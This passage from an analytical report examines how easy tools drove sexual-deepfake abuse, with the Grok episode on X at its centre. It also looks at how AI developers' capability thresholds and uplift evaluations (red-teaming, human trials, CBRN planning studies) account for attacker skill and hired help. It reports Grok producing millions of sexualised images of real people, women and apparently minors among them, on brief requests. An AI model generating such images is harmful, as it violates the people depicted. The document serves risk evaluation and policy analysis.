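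Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, give stronger evidence. They identified 24,105 sexual deepfakes in posts collected from an anonymous image board between 27 January and 8 March 2026. Users post requests, and a small core of producers makes most of the deepfakes, free of charge. The most prolific producer made 780 items.

The requesters may like getting things free, or may enjoy the company, as newcomers to hacking forums do. Some probably still lack the means. About a third of the items were videos, which need considerably more computing power than still images. If so, the set-up problem remains for video, the newer format, and may last only until somebody turns video generation into an easy product too.

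Easier tools also seem to have changed who gets hurt. The older methods needed many pictures of the target, which made celebrities the convenient choice. Cui and colleagues found that 55.8% of the items on the image board depicted people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. I would not put much weight on the size of that change, because MrDeepFakes allowed only celebrities and the image board has no such rule, so some of the difference comes from where the researchers looked. Even on MrDeepFakes, Han and colleagues found that 14% of the people they checked fell well short of the site's standard for fame. The software that sorted celebrities from everyone else was also only 88% accurate in a test on 100 images. Still, the direction makes sense, because a tool that works with very few pictures is most useful to someone who wants a fake of a colleague or a former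 girlfriend.

### Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has its own account on the social network X. A new feature let users ask it to alter pictures of real people. According to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026), a short request in ordinary language was enough. Grok then posted the result publicly.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, give the fullest account of what followed. On 31 December 2025 Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had generated. From that day to 8 January the account posted over 4.4 million images, a fourteenfold increase on the 311,762 of the previous nine days. Three groups estimated how many of Grok's images were sexual:

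| Who estimated | Images examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | A random 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | About 65%, or just over 3 million |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | People in minimal clothing | 53%, of which 81% showed women |

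The third row comes from AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). Multiplying its two percentages gives 43% for women in minimal clothing, close to the newspaper's figure. With a random sample of 20,000, the sampling error in the Center's 65% is less than one percentage point. So the gap between 1.8 million and 3 million comes much more from differences in what each group counted than from sampling error.

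MrDeepFakes, by comparison, took about five years to accumulate its 43,000 videos. The two numbers measure different things, because many of Grok's images showed women in bikinis or underwear, while the site hosted explicit videos that took far longer to make. The Grok estimates also count images rather than users, so we don't know whether millions of people made these pictures or a much smaller number made many each.

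Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations, and several countries banned Grok. On 8 January X limited image generation by the Grok account to paying users. The following week X said the account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then did not respond to most requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. They also found that the limits did not cover Grok's separate app and website.

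### Was it the ease?

Hughes and colleagues use Grok to illustrate the difference between harm that requires a specialist to adapt a model and harm that a public product allows "out of the box". The history of deepfakes fits this distinction well. The capability existed for about eight years before mass use, and for much of that time people who wanted a convincing fake had to learn a difficult craft or pay someone who had. This is good evidence that the difficulty of making deepfakes limited their misuse.

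The flood of images on X is much weaker evidence that friction was the *last* thing holding misuse back. By July 2024, someone with no skill could buy an image for less than a dollar, but the flood came almost a year and a half later, so other changes must explain its timing.

| Way to get a sexual deepfake | What the user had to supply | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Make it with the older tools | Many pictures, software skills, a powerful computer, patience | Hardware and time |
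| Commission it (2023) | A request and a seller willing to do it | $87.50 on average, for a video |
| Use a website (July 2024) | A picture and a payment | 31 cents on average, for an image |
| Ask Grok on X (early January 2026) | A sentence | Nothing, until 8 January |

Price is one candidate. Going from 31 cents to nothing saves little money, but it also saves the user from handing payment details to a disreputable website. Distribution changed too, because Grok was already part of a network where people spend their time, and it published the results to an audience that could copy the idea. Quality had also improved. Han and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which non-experts managed to make deepfakes fairly easily, but not realistic ones. (Realism matters less than one might think, since they also cite research finding that a fake can harm its target whether or not it looks real.)

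Publicity also seems to have increased use. Interest in Grok surged on 31 December, although as far as the reporting shows, the tool did not become easier to use that day. Use would probably have grown anyway as people discovered the new editing feature, but hardly fourteenfold in nine days.

Ease and publicity also multiply each other's effects. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 million people hear about a tool and 5% of them want to try it. If only one in a thousand of those can get it working, it will have 500 users. If nine in ten can, it will have 450,000. But if the easy tool reaches only 10,000 people, it will have 450 users, slightly fewer than the difficult tool with the large audience. Because the effects multiply, it makes little sense to ask what share of the flood was due to ease alone. X could learn more from its own records, for example by comparing users who saw Musk's posts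 with similar users who didn't.

Packaging is also likely to help this kind of abuse more than most others. Making a deepfake takes essentially one technical step, the user can see at once whether it worked, and many people wanted the result and saw little risk in asking for it. A break-in has further steps after the technical one, such as getting paid. A biological attack has many more, and far fewer people want to attempt one. An easy product for one step would leave the others as hard as before. But if that step was the bottleneck, the deepfake case suggests that use could grow very quickly, though it might not do so until well after the product first appears.

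### A ban on the product

On 2 December 2026 the EU began to apply a ban on AI systems that make such images (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Under the wording quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), nobody may supply, deploy or use an AI system that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person, or alters existing pictures to produce them, unless that person has explicitly agreed. A second provision covers child sexual abuse material. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

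The EU ban covers more than websites built to make nudified images. When negotiators reached a provisional deal in May, the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explained that the ban would also apply to systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent such images. That would cover a general-purpose chatbot with weak safeguards. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives abuse detection as one example of an adequate safeguard.

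Lawmakers acted quickly. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, notes that the European Commission's proposal of November 2025 contained no such ban, and that the EU's member states and Parliament added it in 2026. They adopted the final law on 8 July, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that they rushed the prohibitions and bypassed the AI Act's own procedure for adding them.

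All this is aimed at the product. The law can't remove the ability or recall models that people have already downloaded. It covers use as well as sale, but regulators will find it much easier to fine a company than to discover what someone is running on a computer at home. If friction matters as much as the history suggests, a ban may still be worth a lot, because it could deter casual users even while committed producers carry on.

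The EU's ban has applied for only a few days, so there is no evidence yet of its effect, but earlier restrictions give some idea of what to expect. In May 2022 Google stopped people from using its free computing service to train deepfake models. Members of MrDeepFakes soon shared ways round the ban, but also reported interruptions and worried about losing their accounts. Han and colleagues conclude that such measures make deepfakes harder or more expensive to produce but don't end the practice, and may deter people with less money or skill. They base this on forum posts, which can't show how many people quietly gave up. The websites have been harder to suppress. Lakatos, in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, found that some had closed under pressure from platforms, lawsuits and regulators, but that the trade as a whole had adapted.

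### Can agents do the packaging?

Measures against a product rely on there being someone who makes and supplies it. In the deepfake trade, regulators could pursue the people who tuned the models, built the websites and ran the payments. If an agent could build a working tool on request, there would be no seller to fine. In RAND's re-test of its hacking challenges, agents carried out an attack for which people used to need tools and training, but carrying out an attack is a different task from building a specialised tool.

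*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), an AISI study published in October, tested whether coding agents could rebuild specialised AI tools for biology. The agents showed substantial ability to rebuild some of the tools and limited ability to rebuild a highly complex one, though part of their success may have come from remembering published work. The researchers warn that restricting access to a risky tool could be useless if an agent can recreate it from what its developers have published.

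## How should evaluations count a user's skill and the help a user can hire?

Before releasing a model, a developer has to judge what an attacker could do with it. That depends on the attacker's skill and the help they can hire, so every test of a dangerous ability rests on an assumption about the attacker. Zhang argues that evaluators often leave this assumption unstated, so two companies can seem to measure the same risk while assuming different attackers.

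### The user each test assumes

A question set tests the model alone. For example, virologists with doctorates wrote the Virology Capabilities Test's 322 questions about laboratory scenarios. Using the test to predict misuse assumes that the user can describe a problem as precisely as a virologist and recognise the right answer. A high score is therefore better evidence of what a trained person could get from the model than of what a novice could.

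In expert red-teaming, specialists pose as attackers and try to get dangerous help from the model. They know what to ask and can tell good answers from bad ones. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that these exercises end as soon as the model produces something harmful, and that they rarely measure what the same people could do without the model. Red-teaming can therefore show that a model gives dangerous help, but not how many people could use it.

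Results from human trials apply to people who resemble the participants in skill, available time, motivation and permitted tools. Agent tests leave the user almost nothing to do. They assume someone who can state a goal and pay for a long run, and the evaluators do the set-up themselves, as AISI's staff did on their hardest hacking range.

These assumptions affect how widely a reassuring result applies. If experts try hard to get dangerous help and fail, novices will probably fail too, but experts may succeed where novices fail.

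### Skill in the companies' thresholds

Zhang examined the safety policies of 12 AI developers as of April 2026. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker for either hacking or weapons. Others used labels such as "low-skilled" without explaining them. The start-up Magic was unusually precise, describing a malicious person with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, who has three months and a $1 million computing budget. Major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek, have mostly published no such descriptions, although they can't withdraw a model after releasing it.

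The three largest American developers describe users as follows:

| Developer and area | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, chemical and biological weapons | The model significantly helps people "with basic technical backgrounds" with known weapons | The model replaces "scarce human expertise" for a well-resourced team developing a novel weapon |
| OpenAI, chemical and biological weapons | The model helps "novice actors" create known threats | The model enables an expert to develop a novel threat, or needs no human |
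| OpenAI, hacking | The model substantially helps "small organizations" | The model attacks well-protected targets from a general goal or without human intervention |
| Google DeepMind, weapons of mass destruction | The model helps "low- to medium-resourced actors" do significant harm | The model helps the same people do severe harm |

Anthropic's wording comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and OpenAI's comes from its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The wording for Google DeepMind comes from *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the company's policy.

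These thresholds all concern people with at least some technical background. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a basic technical background, and OpenAI defines a novice as someone with "a basic relevant technical background". Many participants in the Active Site trial were less qualified than that, so a model that gave them little help could still cross the lower threshold.

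Google DeepMind defines its attackers by resources instead of skill. This partly accounts for hired help, since money can buy expertise, but the definition is hard to test without knowing how much money counts as "medium" resources.

Anthropic's higher threshold accounts for hired help most clearly. The company imagines a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading universities. A model crosses the threshold if it lets this team do work that would otherwise require "recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists", of whom there might be a few hundred. This definition covers only a model that replaces the specialist, not one that makes a specialist easier to find or lets one specialist advise ten teams.

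The result also depends on which year's tools serve as the baseline. OpenAI measures help for novices against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic measures its higher threshold against the AI models available in 2023. If developers compared each model only with the previous one, they could miss a large change over several releases. Four releases that each raised users' chance of success by 20% would roughly double it.

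### Recent decisions

Anthropic calls its lower threshold CB-1 and its higher one CB-2. In July 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it treated that model as reaching CB-1 too. These decisions are precautionary, so they don't prove that people with basic training can now make weapons. OpenAI likewise says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

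In *Claude Fable 5*, a safety document that also covers Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not reached the higher threshold, CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A model can therefore help a capable team a great deal and still fall below the threshold because it can't replace the specialist.

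*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, agrees that the next version probably fell below CB-2 but criticises the evidence. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the main assessments, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. If one in five qualified experts would have found a way to get seriously dangerous help, a group of three would miss it about half the time. The reviewers also suspect that Anthropic gave the model too small a computing budget on one automated task, and they object that the company reported no outside assessment of these risks.

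In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that this kind of testing would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra. "Critical" is the highest tier in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and a model at that level needs safeguards while it is still in development, even if the company has no plans to release it. The user's skill hardly matters at this level, since the tier for hacking describes a model that can work without a person.

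Google DeepMind's Helen King said in July that the company's models had not reached its critical level for biology, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). The company has little real-world evidence for setting such a level. Its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes its estimates of harm from weapons of mass destruction as "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data.

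### Novices or people with some training?

Novices are worth testing partly because there are so many of them. Imagine a country of 50 million people in which one person in a million wants to kill on a large scale, and one in a thousand has advanced training in biology. If training has no effect on intent, we would expect 50 would-be killers, of whom 0.05 have the training. Novices as a group then pose the greater risk unless a trained person is at least 1,000 times as likely to succeed.

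That ratio is possible for a difficult weapon. If a novice has a one-in-100,000 chance of success and a specialist has a 5% chance, the specialist is 5,000 times as likely to succeed. Nobody knows the real figures, so we can't tell which group matters more just by counting the people in each.

Critics of novice trials point out that known attackers were often trained, like the head of Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme and the microbiologist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters. Trained people can also exploit a new model sooner, because they need less help from it. A trial that tests only novices may therefore reveal a risk only after the model has become useful to trained people.

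People between novices and experts may gain the most. Chan and colleagues suggest that users with basic university training in biology could benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. They expect experts working in their own field to gain mainly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. This is plausible, but it is based on reasoning about users, not on a trial that compared the groups. In RAND's hacking trial, novices seemed to gain more than technical participants, although the difference could easily have been due to chance.

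Novices are also easier to study because researchers can recruit many people with similarly little experience and assign them to groups at random. Experts are scarcer and differ much more from one another. One solution is a crossover trial, in which each expert does two similar tasks in random order, one with AI and one without, and researchers compare the two results. If the correlation between a person's two results is 0.8, a crossover trial needs a tenth as many people as a trial with separate groups, such as 20 instead of 200. But the tasks must be equally hard, and anything an expert learns from the AI in the first task may carry over to the second.

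Another approach ignores the user's skill and relies on strong elicitation, with skilled testers, good agent software and a large computing budget. Zhang cites work by AISI in which success rates on hacking tasks were higher with larger computing budgets, which suggests that tests with small budgets had underestimated the models. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a minimum, because better techniques may appear later.

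Strong elicitation makes most sense if know-how is soon built into products, as happened with deepfakes. What skilled testers achieve today may then be a fair forecast of what ordinary users will achieve later. The forecast is worse where the user has to do physical work or collect the proceeds of a crime, because better prompts don't do either.

To keep human trials useful for longer, Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to estimate how uplift changes with models' scores on standard tests, then predicting a new model's uplift from its scores. Researchers would run another trial only as a check or when the prediction was worrying. But a reliable formula needs results from many trials, and so far there are only a few. Novices in the Active Site laboratory also achieved less than written tests had suggested.

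### What METR learned from the laboratory trial

METR published five lessons from the Active Site trial, written by someone who had helped to run it. The most awkward is that the trial took longer than the few days or weeks a company usually has between finishing a model and deploying it. It took eight weeks, plus more than a year of work by a team of four, and companies released four new leading models while it was running.

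METR therefore recommends running trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests still predict what people can do. A company that found a problem could then strengthen the safeguards on a model it had already released. This wouldn't work for an open-weight model, and it would be dangerous if misuse could cause very great harm in the months between trials.

Cost is less of an obstacle than it might seem. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $400,000 for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, both sets of biology questions. Most of the cost is fixed, so testing an additional model with the same participants adds relatively little. METR thinks the main shortage is of people who can organise such studies well.

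Trials with experts would be harder to run. Organisers would need to recruit whole teams, decide what counts as success in original research, and arrange stricter oversight, because the work could be dangerous. METR wants researchers to start piloting such trials now.

METR also warns that a trial may underestimate what people could do outside it. Participants may be slow to learn how to use a model, and other companies may take months to build tools that make it more helpful. Finally, METR says developers should start work on safeguards before a trial gives alarming results, since filters for dangerous requests probably took months to build. Developers should also decide beforehand which results would make the filters necessary.

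### Different kinds of help

A single uplift figure can't show whether AI gave someone scientific knowledge, helped them avoid the police, or let them try more often. Three recent proposals separate these effects.

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues published nine models of cyber risk. Each combines the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of completing each step and the damage a successful attack would do. They estimated that the AI of the time raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and that all four factors contributed to the increase. AI seemed to help most with getting into a system, running malicious code and causing damage. They found no consistent pattern in whether it helped weaker or stronger attackers more.

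These results are estimates, not measurements. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI in one scenario. For the full set of scenarios, the team had language models play the part of experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as how many people would attack, than about the chance of success. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

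*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) reports a study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. 527 people with limited relevant education wrote plans for imaginary attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some used only the internet, some used a pre-release AI model from the start, and some wrote a plan without AI and revised it with the model the next day. Specialists who didn't know which plans involved AI scored the science separately from operational matters, such as whether the police would stop the attack.

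The amounts of scientific and operational help often differed. For chemical weapons, the model did not improve the science, but it came close to the study's threshold for operational help when people revised their plans. Only the radiological plans improved enough overall to count as "material uplift", and the biological plans improved the least. After the developers added safeguards, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

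Nobody carried out any of the plans, so every success rate in the study is a specialist's judgement. The specialists could not assess whether a plan's writer had the manual skill to carry it out. To count as material uplift, an improvement had to cover at least a tenth of the scoring scale and pass a strict statistical test, both for new plans and for revised ones. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend more lenient tests, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. The finding of no material uplift in biology therefore doesn't mean the model gave no help.

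The participants' plans had to cover the people, materials and equipment they would need. The exercise therefore included hired help, but only in the plans, and only on a small scale because three of the four scenarios involved a lone attacker with $7,500.

In a thesis posted online in August 2026, Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Developers would choose a level for each before designing a test. One of Zhang's examples is a lone graduate researcher with access to a university laboratory, less than $1,000 and several months to prepare. Another is a group of five criminals with at least $50,000 and less than a week. The researcher already knows the science, so evaluators should test whether AI helps an expert with planning. The criminals know less about their target, so a better test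 would measure how much faster they learn about it with AI.

Zhang did not test experimentally whether these profiles predict who benefits from AI. The levels for money draw on 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in today's money. Evidence about expensive operations is much scarcer, and Zhang calls the highest level preliminary. The levels in a profile can be combined in 12,500 ways, so someone still has to decide which few are worth testing.

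Zhang counts the ability to pay for staff and services under money. This is sensible, but it means the attributes can't always vary independently, because a rich novice who finds a good specialist has a better chance of success than a novice without one.

### A user who can hire help

Most trials with novices, including Active Site's, forbid outside help so that they can measure what AI adds. This is good experimental practice, but the result applies only to someone working alone. Consider an operation with these invented success rates:

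| User | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 2% | 4% | 2 | 2 percentage points |
| With hired help | 20% | 22% | 1.1 | 2 percentage points |

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the ratio as the main measure of uplift. By that measure, AI helps the person working alone much more, but it leads to two additional successes among 100 people of either kind. The ratio measures how much more dangerous AI makes each person. Estimating how many more successes to expect from a given number of people requires the gain in percentage points.

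The ratio of success rates with and without AI can be especially misleading for people who already do well. Vaccaro and colleagues give a ratio of 5 as an example of a worrying effect, but someone with a 20% chance of success without AI could reach that only if AI made success certain. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a warning that the model has given people a new ability. But a group of 75 could plausibly have no successes even if the true rate were 3% or 4%.

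AI can also change how many people hire help. It might make a specialist's work faster and therefore cheaper, or help a buyer find a specialist. If 100 people who would have worked alone with AI also hire help, each person's chance of success rises from 4% to 22%, and the expected number of successes rises by 18. Neither trial would measure this effect, because the researchers decide who gets help.

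More generally, suppose N people attempt the operation and a share h of them hire help. If people succeed at rate a alone and rate b with help, then:

Expected successes = N × [(1 − h) × a + h × b]

A trial of people working alone measures how AI changes a, and a trial of people with help measures how it changes b. Neither measures changes in h or N. If 1,000 people attempt the operation and 100 of them hire help at first, the totals are:

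| Situation | Working alone | With hired help | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 900 | 100 | 38 |
| AI, with no change in hiring | 900 | 100 | 58 |
| AI, with 100 more people hiring help | 800 | 200 | 76 |
| AI, with everyone working alone | 1,000 | 0 | 40 |

In the third situation, almost half of the increase comes from the change in hiring. In the last situation, people decide that AI is good enough and stop hiring specialists, so the total barely rises even though AI has doubled the success rate of everyone who works alone.

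The 18 extra successes also depend on new customers choosing sellers as well as existing ones do. If only 10% of the new customers succeeded, the increase would be six. But cheaper help might also attract 100 people who would not otherwise have attempted the operation, which would add 22 successes at the original rate.

Even the direct effects would be hard to measure. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 1,500 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4%, and about 8,700 in each group for a rise from 20% to 22%.

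### Could researchers measure hired help?

A modest improvement would be to report results separately for people with different levels of skill, as Chan and colleagues recommend. This would show whether a small average gain hides a large one among, for example, people with biology degrees. It would also show how much a novice might gain by recruiting someone more skilled, although the pair may do better or worse than the expert alone.

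The main limit is cost. A trial with four skill levels and two groups of 400 people at each level would need 3,200 participants, about 21 times as many as the Active Site trial. Crossover designs could reduce the number of experts needed. Publishing a detailed table would also create a safety problem, because attackers could use it to decide what kind of person to recruit for which step. Zhang proposes a public registry of attacker profiles and test results, with sensitive details removed.

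Researchers could also randomly assign participants to do a harmless task with no help, with AI, with a legitimate expert, or with both AI and an expert. If AI helped people working alone but added nothing for those with an expert, it would probably be replacing the expert's advice. If AI helped people with an expert more than people working alone, the two would complement each other. The high success rates in the Los Alamos pilot, where an expert was on hand, suggest that an expert can have a strong effect.

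Such a trial would be expensive but possible. If 150 people each had ten hours with an expert who charged $200 an hour, the advice would cost $300,000. Researchers would need several experts, because one unusually good teacher could distort the result. Detecting a difference in AI's benefit between people with and without an expert would also take about four times as many participants as detecting an average benefit of the same size.

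A legitimate expert is also a poor substitute for a criminal broker, because the expert won't take the money and disappear, and the participant has no reason to fear the police. The trial would therefore tend to overestimate the value of help bought illegally. Safety rules would limit the trial further, since nobody should arrange for an expert to teach volunteers a dangerous procedure.

This design still wouldn't show whether AI makes people more likely to hire help, because the researchers would assign the expert. They could instead give participants a budget to spend on expert advice and other resources, and randomly vary the price of the advice and whether people had AI. Comparing how much advice people bought at the same price with and without AI would show whether AI increases demand for experts or replaces them. Real attackers would also weigh the risk of arrest and betrayal, so the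 results would be more useful for comparing conditions than for predicting how many criminals would hire someone.

Besides running trials, researchers could track the price of standard criminal services, such as access to a company's network. A fall in price would suggest that more people could afford help, whether or not they used AI themselves. Tracking prices would cost much less than a trial, because police agencies, security companies and universities already collect posts from criminal markets.

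Prices are hard to interpret, however, because cheating and private deals are common. A price could also fall because quality has dropped or police have frightened buyers away, so researchers would need evidence about sales and successful attacks too. A public price list could help buyers recognise suspiciously cheap offers, which would remove some of the distrust that makes these markets work badly. Researchers could reduce that risk by publishing broad averages after a delay and not naming sellers or markets.

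Biology has no known criminal market to track. Researchers could instead follow the prices of legal services, such as contract laboratory work, and how carefully suppliers check their customers. With the suppliers' agreement, testers could place harmless orders that ought to raise suspicion and count how many get through. They should give the detailed results only to the suppliers and regulators, because attackers could use a public list of companies with weak checks to choose where to order.
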